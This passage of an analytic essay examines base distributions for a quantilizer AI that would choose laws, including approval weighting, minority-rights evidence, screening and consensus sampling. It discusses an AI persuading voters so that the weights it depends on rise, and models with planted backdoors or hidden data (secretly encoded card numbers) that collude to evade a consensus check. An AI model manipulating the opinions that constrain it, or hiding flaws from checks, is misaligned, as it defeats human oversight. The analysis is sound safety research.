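The loss is partly deliberate, because this weighting is meant to stay close to laws with a record, and nobody has been able to observe the harm of an idea unlike anything a legislature has enacted. But the weighting also limits what the AI can contribute. If the AI draws a proposal that already had a 60% chance of passing, the law would probably have passed anyway. The AI's main benefit would be rescuing good bills that came fairly close to passing.

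## Weighting by public approval

A bill can be popular for decades and never come close to passing. Asking the public directly would give such a bill the weight that a forecast of passage denies it. Write v(a) for the share of the public that approves of proposal a. Its base probability is that share divided by the sum of the shares for the whole pool:

b(a) = v(a) / Σ v.

Unlike a signature count, this rule reflects opposition. If 60% of people approve of the earlier plan to make prescriptions easier to renew and 2% approve of banning childhood vaccination, the plan gets 30 times as much weight as the ban, even though the ban had 20 times as many signatures.

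The rule also limits how much probability one proposal can get, because approval cannot exceed 100%. If average approval in a pool of 10,000 proposals is 50%, a proposal that everybody approves of gets twice the probability it would have under equal weighting, and a 1% quantilizer would enact it at most 2% of the time.

### How much protection low approval gives

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 proposals are harmful and have 5% approval each, while the other 9,500 have 50% each. Under equal weighting, the harmful share is 5%, so in the worst case a 1% quantilizer is certain to enact a harmful proposal. Weighting by approval reduces the harmful share almost tenfold, to 500 × 0.05 = 25 out of 4,775, or 0.52%. But a 1% quantilizer can make a harmful draw up to 100 times as likely as that share, so the worst-case chance is still 52%.

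The designers could widen the gap by raising approval to a power. If weights are proportional to the cube of approval, a proposal with 5% approval gets a thousandth of the weight of one with 50%, instead of a tenth. The worst-case chance falls to about 0.5%.

However, a higher power also gives more weight to harmful proposals that people like. The last column of the table shows what happens if ten of the 500 harmful proposals have 70% approval.

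| Weight of each proposal | Worst case for a 1% quantilizer: all 500 at 5% approval | Worst case: ten of the 500 at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Approval | 52% | 66% |
| Approval squared | 5.3% | 26% |
| Approval cubed | 0.5% | 29% |
| Approval to the tenth power | near zero | 100% |
| Equal, but only if at least half approve | 0% | 11% |

The majority threshold does best here because it gives no extra weight for popularity beyond 50%. But it excludes a proposal with 49% approval and gives full weight to one with 51%, a difference smaller than the usual margin of error in a survey of 1,000 people. It also weights the admitted proposals equally, so a sponsor with one popular idea could again gain by filing copies.

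Another method draws a citizen at random and then one of the proposals that this citizen approves of. Each person then has the same total influence, whereas weighting by approval gives someone who likes 5,000 proposals 5,000 times as much influence as someone who likes one. This method also limits the effect of submitting many copies of a proposal. If only 5% of people approve of any version of a harmful idea, all its versions together can hold at most 5% of the weight.

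But it also favours people who care about a single issue. If the 2% who want to ban vaccination approve of nothing else, the ban gets 2% of the weight, the same as under the earlier signature count. If the same 5% of people approve of all 500 harmful proposals and nothing else, those proposals get 5% of the weight, no better than under equal weighting.

### When a majority approves of harm

Weighting by approval lowers the base cost only if high-cost proposals tend to be unpopular. The obvious exceptions are proposals that benefit or please a majority but harm a minority. Referendums offer the best evidence on these, because they record voters' views on actual legal texts.

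In *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, Gamble (1997) studied more than three decades of US ballot measures on housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved over three quarters of the initiatives that would have restricted civil rights, compared with a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

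A high rate of passage suggests that weighting by approval would not lower the weight of these measures. It would not raise it much either, since a measure with 55% approval gets only 1.1 times the weight of one with 50%.

The political scientists Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler disputed how far her result generalizes. In *Direct Democracy and Minority Rights* (1998), they argued that larger and more diverse electorates are less likely to restrict a minority's rights. Many votes on such measures are local. The Williams Institute (2009), which updated Gamble's work on gay rights, counted 120 ballot measures from 1974 to 2009, excluding those on marriage, and 92 were local.

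Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, objected that Gamble and others had looked only at measures aimed at minorities. They used exit polls to study 51 California propositions from 1978 to 2000 and found that, overall, Latino, black and Asian American voters each had a 59% to 60% chance of being on the winning side, compared with 62% for white voters. On the six propositions that directly targeted ethnic minorities, the chance was 71% for white voters, 64% for black voters, 56% for Asian Americans and 40% for Latinos.

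Hajnal and colleagues say such measures make up less than 5% of the total, although the eight they list out of 128 are 6%. Either figure is alarming for a 1% quantilizer, even if it may be reassuring about California's system as a whole, because these measures could fill the top 1% several times over if the AI's score ignored minority rights. Counting wins and losses also gives every defeat the same weight, whether a voter loses a bond issue or access to public services.

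Dyck and Lascher, two political scientists, write that ballot initiatives on minority rights almost always aim to restrict them. Of the Williams Institute's 120 measures, 115 sought to repeal or prevent protections or to require discriminatory conduct. Sponsors may also choose places where they expect to win. If so, Gamble's figure overstates how readily the wider public would approve such measures.

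*Bypassing the Representational Filter?* (2021) reports conflicting findings from comparisons between voters and legislators in the United States. Switzerland provides a cleaner test, because citizens in many municipalities used to vote on their neighbours' applications for citizenship. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found that naturalization rates rose by about 60% once elected politicians decided instead. These decisions concerned individuals rather than laws, but they suggest that legislators sometimes block harm that voters would approve.

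Campaigns for such measures can also do damage that the bound leaves out, because it counts only the harm from enacting a proposal. In 2004, several US states voted on banning same-sex marriage. According to an analysis published by LSE (2013), the predicted probability that a religious American became more hostile to gay people was 29% in states with a ban on the ballot and 11% elsewhere. If approval determined which laws an AI might enact, sponsors would have reason to campaign year-round, including for proposals that the AI never draws.

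### Counting approval across opposed groups

One remedy is to give a proposal much weight only if opposing groups all approve of it. Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements, has a score for this called *group-aware consensus*. Its software sorts participants into groups that vote alike and multiplies together the share of each group that agrees:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

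With two groups, a statement supported by 90% of one and 10% of the other scores 0.09, while a statement supported by half of each scores 0.25.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used this score to choose rules for a language model. They recruited 1,002 US adults, who submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and irrelevant requests. The software found two groups, and the scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96.

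Huang and colleagues kept statements scoring above about 0.72. They chose that cutoff to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing rules, and had no principled reason for it. They also mention the option of keeping every statement and weighting it by its score, which is close to what a quantilizer needs.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) instead scores a proposal by its lowest approval in any group, with groups based on age, gender, religion, race and political party. The next table shows both scores for four California measures that passed, using exit-poll results that Hajnal and colleagues report. The last row is an imaginary measure for comparison.

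| Measure | White | Black | Latino | Asian American | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English as official language (1986) | 71% | 60% | 38% | 45% | 38% | 0.073 |
| No public services for illegal immigrants (1994) | 63% | 47% | 23% | 47% | 23% | 0.032 |
| End of affirmative action (1996) | 59% | 26% | 24% | 39% | 24% | 0.014 |
| End of bilingual education (1998) | 67% | 48% | 37% | 57% | 37% | 0.068 |
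| Equal support in every group | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.130 |

Weighting by plain approval would have given the affirmative action measure, which won about 55% of the vote, nearly as much weight as the imaginary measure. The lowest-approval score gives it two fifths as much weight, and the product gives it one ninth as much. Even this ninefold reduction is small compared with the factor of 100 by which a 1% quantilizer can raise a proposal's probability.

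When a proposal is equally popular in all four groups, the product also gives it a weight proportional to the fourth power of its approval. This strongly suppresses unpopular proposals but boosts harmful ones that every group likes. The lowest-approval score avoids this effect.

Neither score protects a minority that isn't counted as a separate group. If software divides a country into two camps by how people vote, a religious community that makes up 2% of the population is absorbed into one or both camps. Demographic categories, which the designers have to choose, can miss people too.

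Requiring agreement also gives each group something close to a veto. A group hostile to a minority can block the repeal of a law that discriminates against that minority. This keeps the AI from enacting some of the most valuable proposals, though it doesn't raise the base cost.

A search for consensus can hide disagreement that designers ought to know about. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes a project by Chatham House and the Taiwanese group vTaiwan that, for this reason, grouped related statements by theme instead of extracting the most popular ones. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the company's published rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules that respondents disagreed with. Rules for a chatbot are far shorter and simpler than most bills, so these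 exercises provide little evidence of how well people would judge legislation.

### Where the public and experts disagree

People may also approve of a proposal because they misjudge its effects. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared surveys of about 1,000 US households with the answers of some 40 leading economists. Across 19 statements, the shares of the two groups that agreed differed by an average of 35 percentage points. The gap tended to be widest where the economists agreed most with one another.

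For example, 76% of the public but only 11% of the economists thought that "Buy American" rules helped manufacturing employment. Only 23% of the public thought a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel standards for cars, compared with 93% of the economists. Telling people that nearly all experts favoured the tax raised the public's share to just 26%.

This is partly because people doubted the economists' assumptions. Sapienza and Zingales asked those who preferred car standards whether they would switch to a carbon tax if the government promised to offset it by cutting other taxes. Only 17% said yes, and about half of the rest said they didn't trust the government to keep the promise. If a bill imposes a carbon tax and leaves the offsetting cuts to a later law, these people may be judging it more accurately than the economists.

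The public can also notice losses that a score leaves out. Of the people who thought the North American Free Trade Agreement had made the average citizen worse off, 20% said they were worse off themselves. That is weak evidence about the average citizen, but useful to an AI that scores proposals by economic growth and ignores who loses from it.

A decade later, Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ on big policy questions?* found an average gap of 25 points on ten newer statements. Among people with a clear opinion, 80% of the public but only 7% of the experts agreed with a law against excessive prices during shortages. Both groups almost unanimously wanted secure supplies of computer chips. The public sample had only 100 people, though, and just 40 of them had an opinion on the pricing law.

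These gaps make a quantilizer safer in some cases. An AI trained on economists' views would give the pricing law a low score, so the law's popularity would hardly matter. The same AI might give a carbon tax a high score, but 23% approval would give the tax less than half the weight of a proposal with 50%, or about a tenth if the designers cubed the figures. A proposal has a good chance only if the AI scores it highly and the public approves of it. This reduces the risk from errors that only one of them makes, but not from errors they share. It also makes some good proposals unlikely to be chosen.

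### What survey answers measure

Sapienza and Zingales reworded some questions for the public, which could explain part of the gap. But Nordhaus and Rivers (2023), in *The People and the Experts*, put identical questions to about 2,000 Americans and 36 economists and still found large differences. They also found that the public held many of its views weakly. On average, 25% of people answered "don't know", about 15% changed their answer when the question was reversed, and people tended to answer differently when asked again later.

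That 15% could undo much of the benefit of cubing approval. In the pool with 500 harmful proposals at 5% approval, suppose that 15% of respondents agree with whatever they read. Measured approval rises to about 19% for the harmful proposals and 57.5% for the others. With cubed weights, a 1% quantilizer's worst-case chance of drawing a harmful proposal rises from 0.5% to about 20%. The designers could prevent this by asking each person whether they agree with a statement for the proposal and with one against it, and counting approval only when the two answers are consistent.

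They also have to decide whether to count people who have no opinion. The pricing law had 80% approval among those who took a side but only 32% among everyone in the sample. With cubed weights, the first figure gives it about 16 times as much weight as the second. Counting only people with an opinion could let a small group of enthusiasts give an obscure proposal a high weight, while counting everyone penalizes proposals that few people have heard of.

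Some opinions aren't about the proposal. In a survey in Cincinnati in the late 1970s, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Approval can also depend more on a proposal's wording than on its content. For decades, the US General Social Survey has found that about a quarter of Americans think the government spends too little on "welfare", but about two thirds think it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". Cubing those shares would give the second wording nearly 20 times the weight of the first.

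People may also answer a broader question than the one they were asked. Sapienza and Zingales found that 92% of economists thought the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53% thought its benefits exceeded its costs. Among the public, the figures were 46% and 43%, as if people had treated the two questions as the same. A respondent who approves of a bill may likewise be endorsing its aim, whereas the AI would enact its text.

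Few people would read that text, so somebody would have to summarize every proposal, and whoever wrote the summaries would have considerable power over the weights. A survey of 10,000 proposals would also need about 36,000 participants to get as many votes per proposal as Anthropic's exercise, which had 275 statements, got per statement.

### Opinions after deliberation

People often change their minds when they have time to learn about a proposal and discuss it. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), by James Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn, reports an experiment called America in One Room. It brought more than 500 registered US voters together for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five major issues with balanced briefings, moderators and experts. A control group answered the same questions but did not attend.

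The participants moved towards the centre far more than the control group did. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Proposals that appeal to one party's supporters would therefore lose weight if the designers measured approval after deliberation. The experiment measured opinions rather than the results of laws, so it doesn't show that the proposals people came to prefer would do less hidden harm.

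At five issues a weekend, reviewing 10,000 proposals would take far too long. But a citizens' jury could examine only the proposal that the quantilizer draws, where a mistake matters most, and could reject it and leave the law as it is. The bound would still hold, as it does with any veto of that kind.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a similar body for choosing the rules that AI models follow. A hundred randomly selected Americans would receive a three-month briefing and then choose three sets of rules from a pool, without drafting any themselves. Any member of the public could add a set to the pool by gathering 100,000 signatures. Nobody has tried this, and much would depend on who wrote the briefings.

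### Keeping approval out of the AI's reach

An AI whose choices depend on public approval must not be able to change that approval, but AI systems have become very good at changing opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a UK policy stance, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

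AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Of the people who were initially opposed, 48% supported the stance being argued after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The debaters had picked stances they expected to argue well, so it might be harder to persuade people to support extreme proposals.

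But suppose an AI did win over 48% of the opponents of a harmful proposal that started with 5% approval. Approval would rise to about 51%, giving the proposal roughly ten times its previous weight. A 1% quantilizer could then multiply its probability by another 100, making it up to 1,000 times as likely as in a lottery based on people's original opinions. With cubed weights, it could be up to about 100,000 times as likely. The bound would still hold for the new weights, but those weights would now depend on the AI's judgement.

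In a pool of 10,000, one such proposal would still have a modest chance of being enacted. If the AI had the same success with all 500 harmful proposals, their share would return to about 5%, and a 1% quantilizer could again be certain to draw one.

This could happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose the AI explains to voters why it scores certain bills highly. If it overrates a bill because it misses some harm, its explanation will leave out that harm too, while making the bill more popular. Approval would then rise for the proposals that the weighting is supposed to make less likely to be chosen.

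Voters could not be relied on to spot the errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far it shifted opinion. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

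Limiting the AI to human typing speed and message length only made it as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching, rather than more persuasive. Waiting reduced its effect more, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. The designers could therefore measure approval months after any contact with the AI, as long as people don't keep talking to it in the meantime.

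It would be safer to collect approval before the AI scores the proposals, when it has no favourites to promote. People, rather than the AI, could write the summaries, and the survey could use an anonymous random sample, so that anyone who wanted to sway the result would have to persuade the whole country. This would also make it harder for sponsors to sway the result with their own AI systems, although a rich sponsor could still try.

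None of this would isolate people from an AI they consult every day about their taxes, health and the news. It could shape their opinions of next year's proposals long before anyone files them. Designers can be sure a survey was free of the AI's influence only if it was taken before the AI came into use, and surveys that old don't cover new proposals.

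## The four weightings compared and combined

Each of the four weightings has its own weakness, and nobody appears to have compared them on the same set. The comparison here uses an invented pool of 10,000 proposals.

### One invented pool

| Group | Number | Cost of each | Supporters | Chance of passage | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6,000 | 0 | 5 | 5% | 60% |
| Mainstream | 3,000 | 1 | 20 | 2% | 50% |
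| Popular but harmful | 100 | 100 | 40 | 3% | 60% |
| Fringe but harmless | 850 | 1 | 2 | 0.05% | 15% |
| Fringe and harmful | 50 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | 3% |

The figures are guesses that roughly follow the evidence in earlier sections. For example, the average chance of passage is 3.6%, close to the 4% of bills that became law in Nay's data. Harmful fringe proposals have a few more supporters than harmless ones, on the assumption that extreme causes attract committed people.

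Each group's weight is its number of proposals times its value in the relevant column, divided by the total for all groups. Under sponsor support, the 100 popular but harmful proposals have 4,000 of the pool's 95,900 supporters, or 4.2% of the weight, compared with 1% under equal weighting.

| | Equal | Sponsor support | Passage | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of a random draw | 6.4 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
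| Cost bound for a 1% quantilizer | 639 | 690 | 101 | 173 |
| Highest cost a 1% quantilizer could reach | 550 | 288 | 84 | 126 |
| Worst-case chance of a fringe harmful draw | 50% | 21% | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| Weight left to harmless fringe proposals | 8.5% | 1.8% | 0.12% | 2.4% |

Weighting by passage has the lowest cost and leaves the least room for new ideas. Sponsor support has the worst bound of the four, but it does much better than equal weighting in the third row. The bound assumes that all the harmful proposals could fit into the top 1%. Under sponsor support they hold 4.4% of the weight, so most of them cannot fit. With a 10% quantilizer they all fit, and the highest reachable costs are 61 for equal weighting and 63 for sponsor support.

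A plain lottery over this pool, with no optimization by the AI, has an expected cost slightly above 1 per decision even under the best weighting. A society that would tolerate an expected cost of at most 1 therefore could not accept even the lottery.

The next table divides the expected cost of a random draw by its source.

| Source | Equal | Sponsor support | Passage | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
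| Fringe and harmful | 5.00 | 2.09 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Popular but harmful | 1.00 | 4.17 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| Everything else | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Compared with equal weighting, weighting by passage cuts the cost of fringe harm about 360-fold but the cost of popular harm by only 17%. Popular harm then makes up 82% of the remaining cost, compared with 66% under weighting by approval and 60% under weighting by sponsor support. All three weightings suppress fringe harm and leave popular harm as the main danger, and two of them make popular harm more likely than equal weighting does.

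### What reverses the order

The ranking depends on inputs that designers would know poorly. Each row below changes one input and leaves the rest of the pool unchanged.

| Change | Weighting affected | Expected cost before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular harmful proposals have a 6% chance of passage | Passage | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| They have a 95% chance, in a captured legislature | Passage | 1.0 | 21 |
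| The forecaster gives every fringe proposal a 1% chance | Passage | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 15% of survey respondents agree with whatever they read | Approval | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Fringe harmful proposals have one supporter each | Sponsor support | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| They have 40 supporters each | Sponsor support | 6.9 | 25 |
| The pool contains ten copies of each of them | Equal | 6.4 | 49 |

Weighting by chance of passage does worse than weighting by approval if either the chance that popular harmful proposals pass is doubled or forecasts for hopeless bills are off by one percentage point. Weighting by sponsor support does better than equal weighting if harmful fringe proposals attract support only from their authors, as McLaughlin's did, but far worse if they attract a devoted following.

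The results also depend on how severe popular harm is. If each popular harmful proposal had a cost of 1,000, like the fringe ones, the expected costs would be 15 for equal weighting, 44 for sponsor support, 8 for passage and 12 for approval. Passage would still have the lowest expected cost, but the expected cost under equal weighting would be less than twice as high, instead of six times as high.

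The comparison so far also uses the same q for every weighting, although a 1% quantilizer doesn't reach equally good proposals under each. Suppose the designers want the AI to choose among the hundred highest-scoring proposals, all of them harmless, and set q to exactly their total weight. The bound then depends on which group those proposals come from.

| The hundred best proposals are | Equal | Sponsor support | Passage | Approval |
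|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 639 | 1,323 | 73 | 152 |
| Mainstream | 639 | 331 | 183 | 183 |
| Fringe but harmless | 639 | 3,309 | 7,309 | 609 |

The worst proposal in the pool has a cost of 1,000, so any bound above that rules out nothing. Weighting by passage is the safest way to choose among routine bills and ties with weighting by approval for mainstream ones. It is the worst way to reach fringe ideas, because the AI must shrink q to about 0.014% before those ideas fill the top of the ranking. Designers who want an AI to find neglected ideas should therefore choose a different weighting from those who want it to pick sensible routine bills, even for the same pool.

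### Screening out harmful proposals

Every weighting improves if somebody removes harmful proposals first. Suppose a legal or human rights screen catches 90% of the fringe harmful proposals but only 30% of the popular ones, because the officials who run it share many of the majority's views.

| | Equal | Sponsor support | Passage | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost before screening | 6.4 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
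| Expected cost after screening | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Worst-case chance of a fringe harmful draw by a 1% quantilizer, after screening | 5% | 2.1% | 0.014% | 0.28% |

Equal weighting gains most, because harm from fringe proposals was its main problem. Passage weighting gains least, because the forecast had already reduced most of that harm.

Even 30% may be too high for popular harm. Swiss citizens can propose a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, and parliament checks its validity before the public votes. *The Legal Limits of Popular Initiatives in Switzerland* (Moeckli, 2017) counts 209 initiatives that went to a vote and only four that parliament had declared wholly invalid. Two of the four mixed unrelated subjects, and one set a deadline that had become impossible to meet. Only one failed for violating fundamental rights, a 1996 proposal to expel at once all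 asylum seekers who had entered illegally. Parliament also struck out part of another initiative in 2015.

The screen let through a ban on building minarets, which 58% of voters approved in 2009, and the automatic expulsion of foreigners convicted of certain crimes, which 53% approved in 2010. Moeckli (2011) reports in *Of Minarets and Foreign Criminals* that those crimes included benefit fraud and that the government had warned before the vote that the measure would conflict with human rights. Parliament could not stop it on that ground, because under the constitution an initiative is invalid only if it breaks "peremptory" norms of international law, such as the bans on torture, slavery and genocide.

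Designers could set a stricter test. In 2011 the Swiss government suggested invalidating any initiative that violated the core of a fundamental right, for instance by restoring the death penalty or permitting forced marriage. A milder suggestion was to print a warning on the signature sheets of initiatives that conflict with international law. Moeckli welcomes better information but thinks it naive to expect that it would lead to fewer such initiatives, since most Swiss voters seem to care little about the legal implications.

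Who applies the test matters as much as its wording. No court can overrule the Swiss parliament on validity, and its members often argue from politics rather than law. In New Zealand, lawyers check every bill except appropriation bills and advise the Attorney-General, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Advice on consistency of Bills with the Bill of Rights Act*. The Attorney-General reports any unjustified breach to Parliament. Price (2010), in *Bill of Yeah Rights*, quotes the justice minister as saying that there had been 57 such reports in twenty years and governments had ignored about one a year. Canada used similar criteria and had issued no reports by the time New Zealand had issued 35. The designers of a quantilizer could at least make an adverse report binding.

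International IDEA's *Issues excluded from being the subject of an initiative* shows that the Swiss constitution allows parliament to invalidate an initiative "in whole or in part". A quantilizer's screen could not copy the power to invalidate part of a proposal, because striking out a harmful clause is an amendment, which the bound does not cover. The screen must therefore accept or reject each proposal whole.

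Screening may also reduce the risk from the AI less than it reduces the expected cost of a random draw. Suppose that under equal weighting only five of the 50 fringe harmful proposals reach the AI's top hundred, and the screen misses exactly those five because their harm is hard to see. The expected cost of a random draw still falls by three quarters, but the AI's chance of drawing a harmful proposal stays at about 5%, because the AI would never have chosen the 45 proposals that the screen removed. Testing a screen on random proposals would not reveal this, so the designers should test it on the ones the AI ranks highest.

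Wrongly rejecting harmless proposals hardly affects the bound. If the screen rejected half of the 850 harmless fringe proposals, each remaining proposal's weight under equal weighting would rise by only about 4%. The people who lose out would be those with unfamiliar ideas, which a cautious official may easily mistake for dangerous ones.

### Keeping the law as it is

The designers can also add "change nothing" to the pool as an option with a cost of zero. This helps most when the AI scores few proposals higher than leaving the law alone. Suppose only 40 of the 10,000 score higher. Under equal weighting, a 1% quantilizer without this option draws from the top hundred, so 60% of the time it enacts a proposal that it scores as worse than the existing law. If the designers give the option a weight of 1%, the AI keeps the existing law in those cases instead.

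If a hundred or more proposals outscore the option, the AI never draws it, and its weight is only padding, like the trivial bills in the earlier example. Requiring a proposal to beat the status quo by a wide margin would not help much either, because a proposal that earns its score from an error in the scoring rule may clear any margin that good proposals can.

The designers could instead take part of the decision away from the AI, for example by tossing a coin before each draw and leaving policy unchanged if it lands heads. This halves the expected hidden cost however the AI ranks the proposals, but it also halves the expected benefits.

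This analysis defines inaction as harmless, even when it lets harm continue. Japan's sterilization law stayed in force for 48 years. If an AI had kept drawing "change nothing" during that time while a repeal bill was in the pool, its hidden cost would have been zero. Some decisions, such as what to do about a budget that expires at the end of the year, have no neutral default. For those, the designers would have to define in advance what counts as keeping the law as it is, or leave the decision to the legislature.

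### Consensus sampling

Choosing one weighting requires knowing which is safest, but small changes in the inputs can reverse the safety ranking. Averaging all four doesn't solve this problem, because the average has an expected cost of 4.0 in the invented pool, and a single very bad weighting can greatly raise the average's expected cost.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a better way to combine distributions when some are safe and nobody knows which. Kalai and colleagues had in mind AI models whose outputs may contain flaws that no inspection could find, such as a security hole planted in a long program. They reason that an output is more likely to be safe if several models could easily have produced it, since a planted flaw usually has a high probability under only the model that planted it.

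The designers have k distributions and choose a number s that they believe to be safe. They also choose a number of rounds, R.

1. Pick one of the k distributions at random and draw an option from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k distributions gives this option.
3. Accept the option with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the option fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

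The proof resembles the quantilizer's. In any one round, the chance of drawing a particular option is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the s lowest. Over R rounds, the chance of returning the option is at most R times as large. The s lowest probabilities for an option can't average more than its probabilities under any other s of the distributions, including the s safest. Multiplying by cost and adding up over all options gives

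expected cost ≤ R × (average expected cost of the s safest distributions).

The other distributions can be arbitrarily bad, and the designers don't need to know which ones they are. Kalai and colleagues state the result for outputs that are either safe or unsafe, and add that it extends to graded costs.

The drawback is that the method may abstain, returning no option. Let Z be the sum, over all options, of the average of the s lowest probabilities. Each round succeeds with probability Z, and the method abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. If the distributions assign probability to entirely different options, Z is zero and the method always abstains. If more than half of the distributions are safe and overlap, the remaining minority cannot make Z zero. With three distributions, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of abstaining is at most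 0.9ᴿ, or 12% after twenty rounds. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no method can abstain less often without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

A small test of consensus sampling used three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The source with the hidden numbers was easy to catch because it put all of its probability on its own pictures.

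Low overlap is a serious obstacle for language models, since two models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text. It is much less of an obstacle for a fixed list of proposals. In the invented pool, equal weighting and approval overlap by 92%, and the least similar pair, sponsor support and passage, overlap by 49%.

### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, a December 2025 follow-up, objects that frequent abstention makes the method impractical. It adds that colluding models can increase abstention by giving safe answers such low probabilities that they fail the acceptance test. Its alternative records the rejected options. After R rejections, it takes the few options that came closest to acceptance, sums each one's probabilities under the distributions that favour it most, and returns the one with the highest total.

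In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, safe models supplied the answer 83% of the time under the new method and 20% under the original, which abstained 72% of the time. But these figures imply that unsafe models supplied the answer about twice as often under the new method, 17% of the time compared with 8%. When the unsafe models colluded, they supplied it 32% of the time under the new method and 16% under the original.

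That may be a reasonable trade-off for a chatbot, and the follow-up argues that refusing is unacceptable in ordinary tasks such as mathematics or medical diagnosis. But a lawmaking AI that abstains leaves the existing law in place and adds no hidden harm. The final step would also be risky for legislation, because bought signatures or a captured legislature would produce a bill that one or two weightings favour heavily.

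### Consensus among the four weightings

Applied to the invented pool with s = 2, the original method accepts each proposal according to its two lowest weights.

| Group | Share of the plain mixture | Chance of acceptance | Share of accepted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60.5% | 75% | 65.2% |
| Mainstream | 34.4% | 65% | 32.1% |
| Popular but harmful | 1.8% | 51% | 1.3% |
| Fringe but harmless | 3.2% | 30% | 1.4% |
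| Fringe and harmful | 0.18% | 8% | 0.02% |

A round succeeds 70% of the time, and the accepted proposals have an expected cost of about 1.9, less than half that of the mixture. Other values of s give a higher expected cost. Using only the lowest weight (s = 1) raises it to 2.1 and makes 51% of rounds fail, and averaging the three lowest (s = 3) raises it to 2.5.

The cost is 1.0 with the passage weighting alone and 1.7 with the approval weighting alone, so designers who knew that their forecasts were sound would do better without the consensus. For designers who don't know, the consensus is protection against unsound forecasts. The next table shows the results of corrupting one weighting at a time.

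| | Corrupted weighting alone | Plain mixture | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing corrupted | | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Captured legislature: popular harmful proposals have a 95% chance of passage | 21 | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Bought signatures: 1,000 supporters for each fringe harmful proposal | 346 | 89 | 2.0 |

Consensus gives no similar protection against copies. Each copy is a new proposal with its own weight under all four rules, so ten copies of an idea together have almost ten times the weight of one copy in the consensus. The designers would still have to merge duplicates.

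With a fixed list, the designers can skip the rounds. They can give each proposal the average of its two lowest weights and assign the missing 30% to keeping the law as it is. A quantilizer can then draw from this base distribution, which has an expected cost of 1.3. A 1% quantilizer's bound is then 130, and its worst-case chance of drawing a harmful fringe proposal is 1.5%. Part of that improvement comes from optimizing less, because the AI now effectively draws from the top 1.4% of the actual proposals.

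Scaling the weights back up to 100% so that the AI always enacts something could be disastrous. Suppose a group controls two of the four weightings and puts all their weight on one harmful proposal. Every other proposal then has two weights of zero and is eliminated. The harmful one keeps the small average of its two honest weights, about 0.005% for a fringe proposal in this pool. If the remaining weight goes to keeping the current law, a 1% quantilizer enacts the harmful proposal at most 0.5% of the time. If the designers rescale instead, that proposal is the only option left and the AI enacts it every time. Even without rescaling, the group can paralyse the AI, because four weightings with s = 2 don't give the honest ones a majority.

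Popular harmful proposals still pass the consensus. They account for 1.3 of its expected cost of 1.9, and they make up a larger share of accepted proposals than under equal weighting. If each had a cost of 1,000, the consensus's expected cost would be about 14. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar limit for AI models. Their method can defeat a hidden trigger an attacker has planted in a few models, but not a trick that works on nearly all of them, because the models agree on the unsafe answer. A prejudice shared by sponsors, legislators and the public resembles that trick, while bought signatures resemble the planted trigger.

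A fifth weighting would help if it came from people who object to the harm, such as the minority concerned or voters in another country. If it gave the popular harmful proposals no weight, their share of the consensus would fall by roughly half. But someone would have to notice that it was needed, and designers who share the prejudice would have no reason to check.
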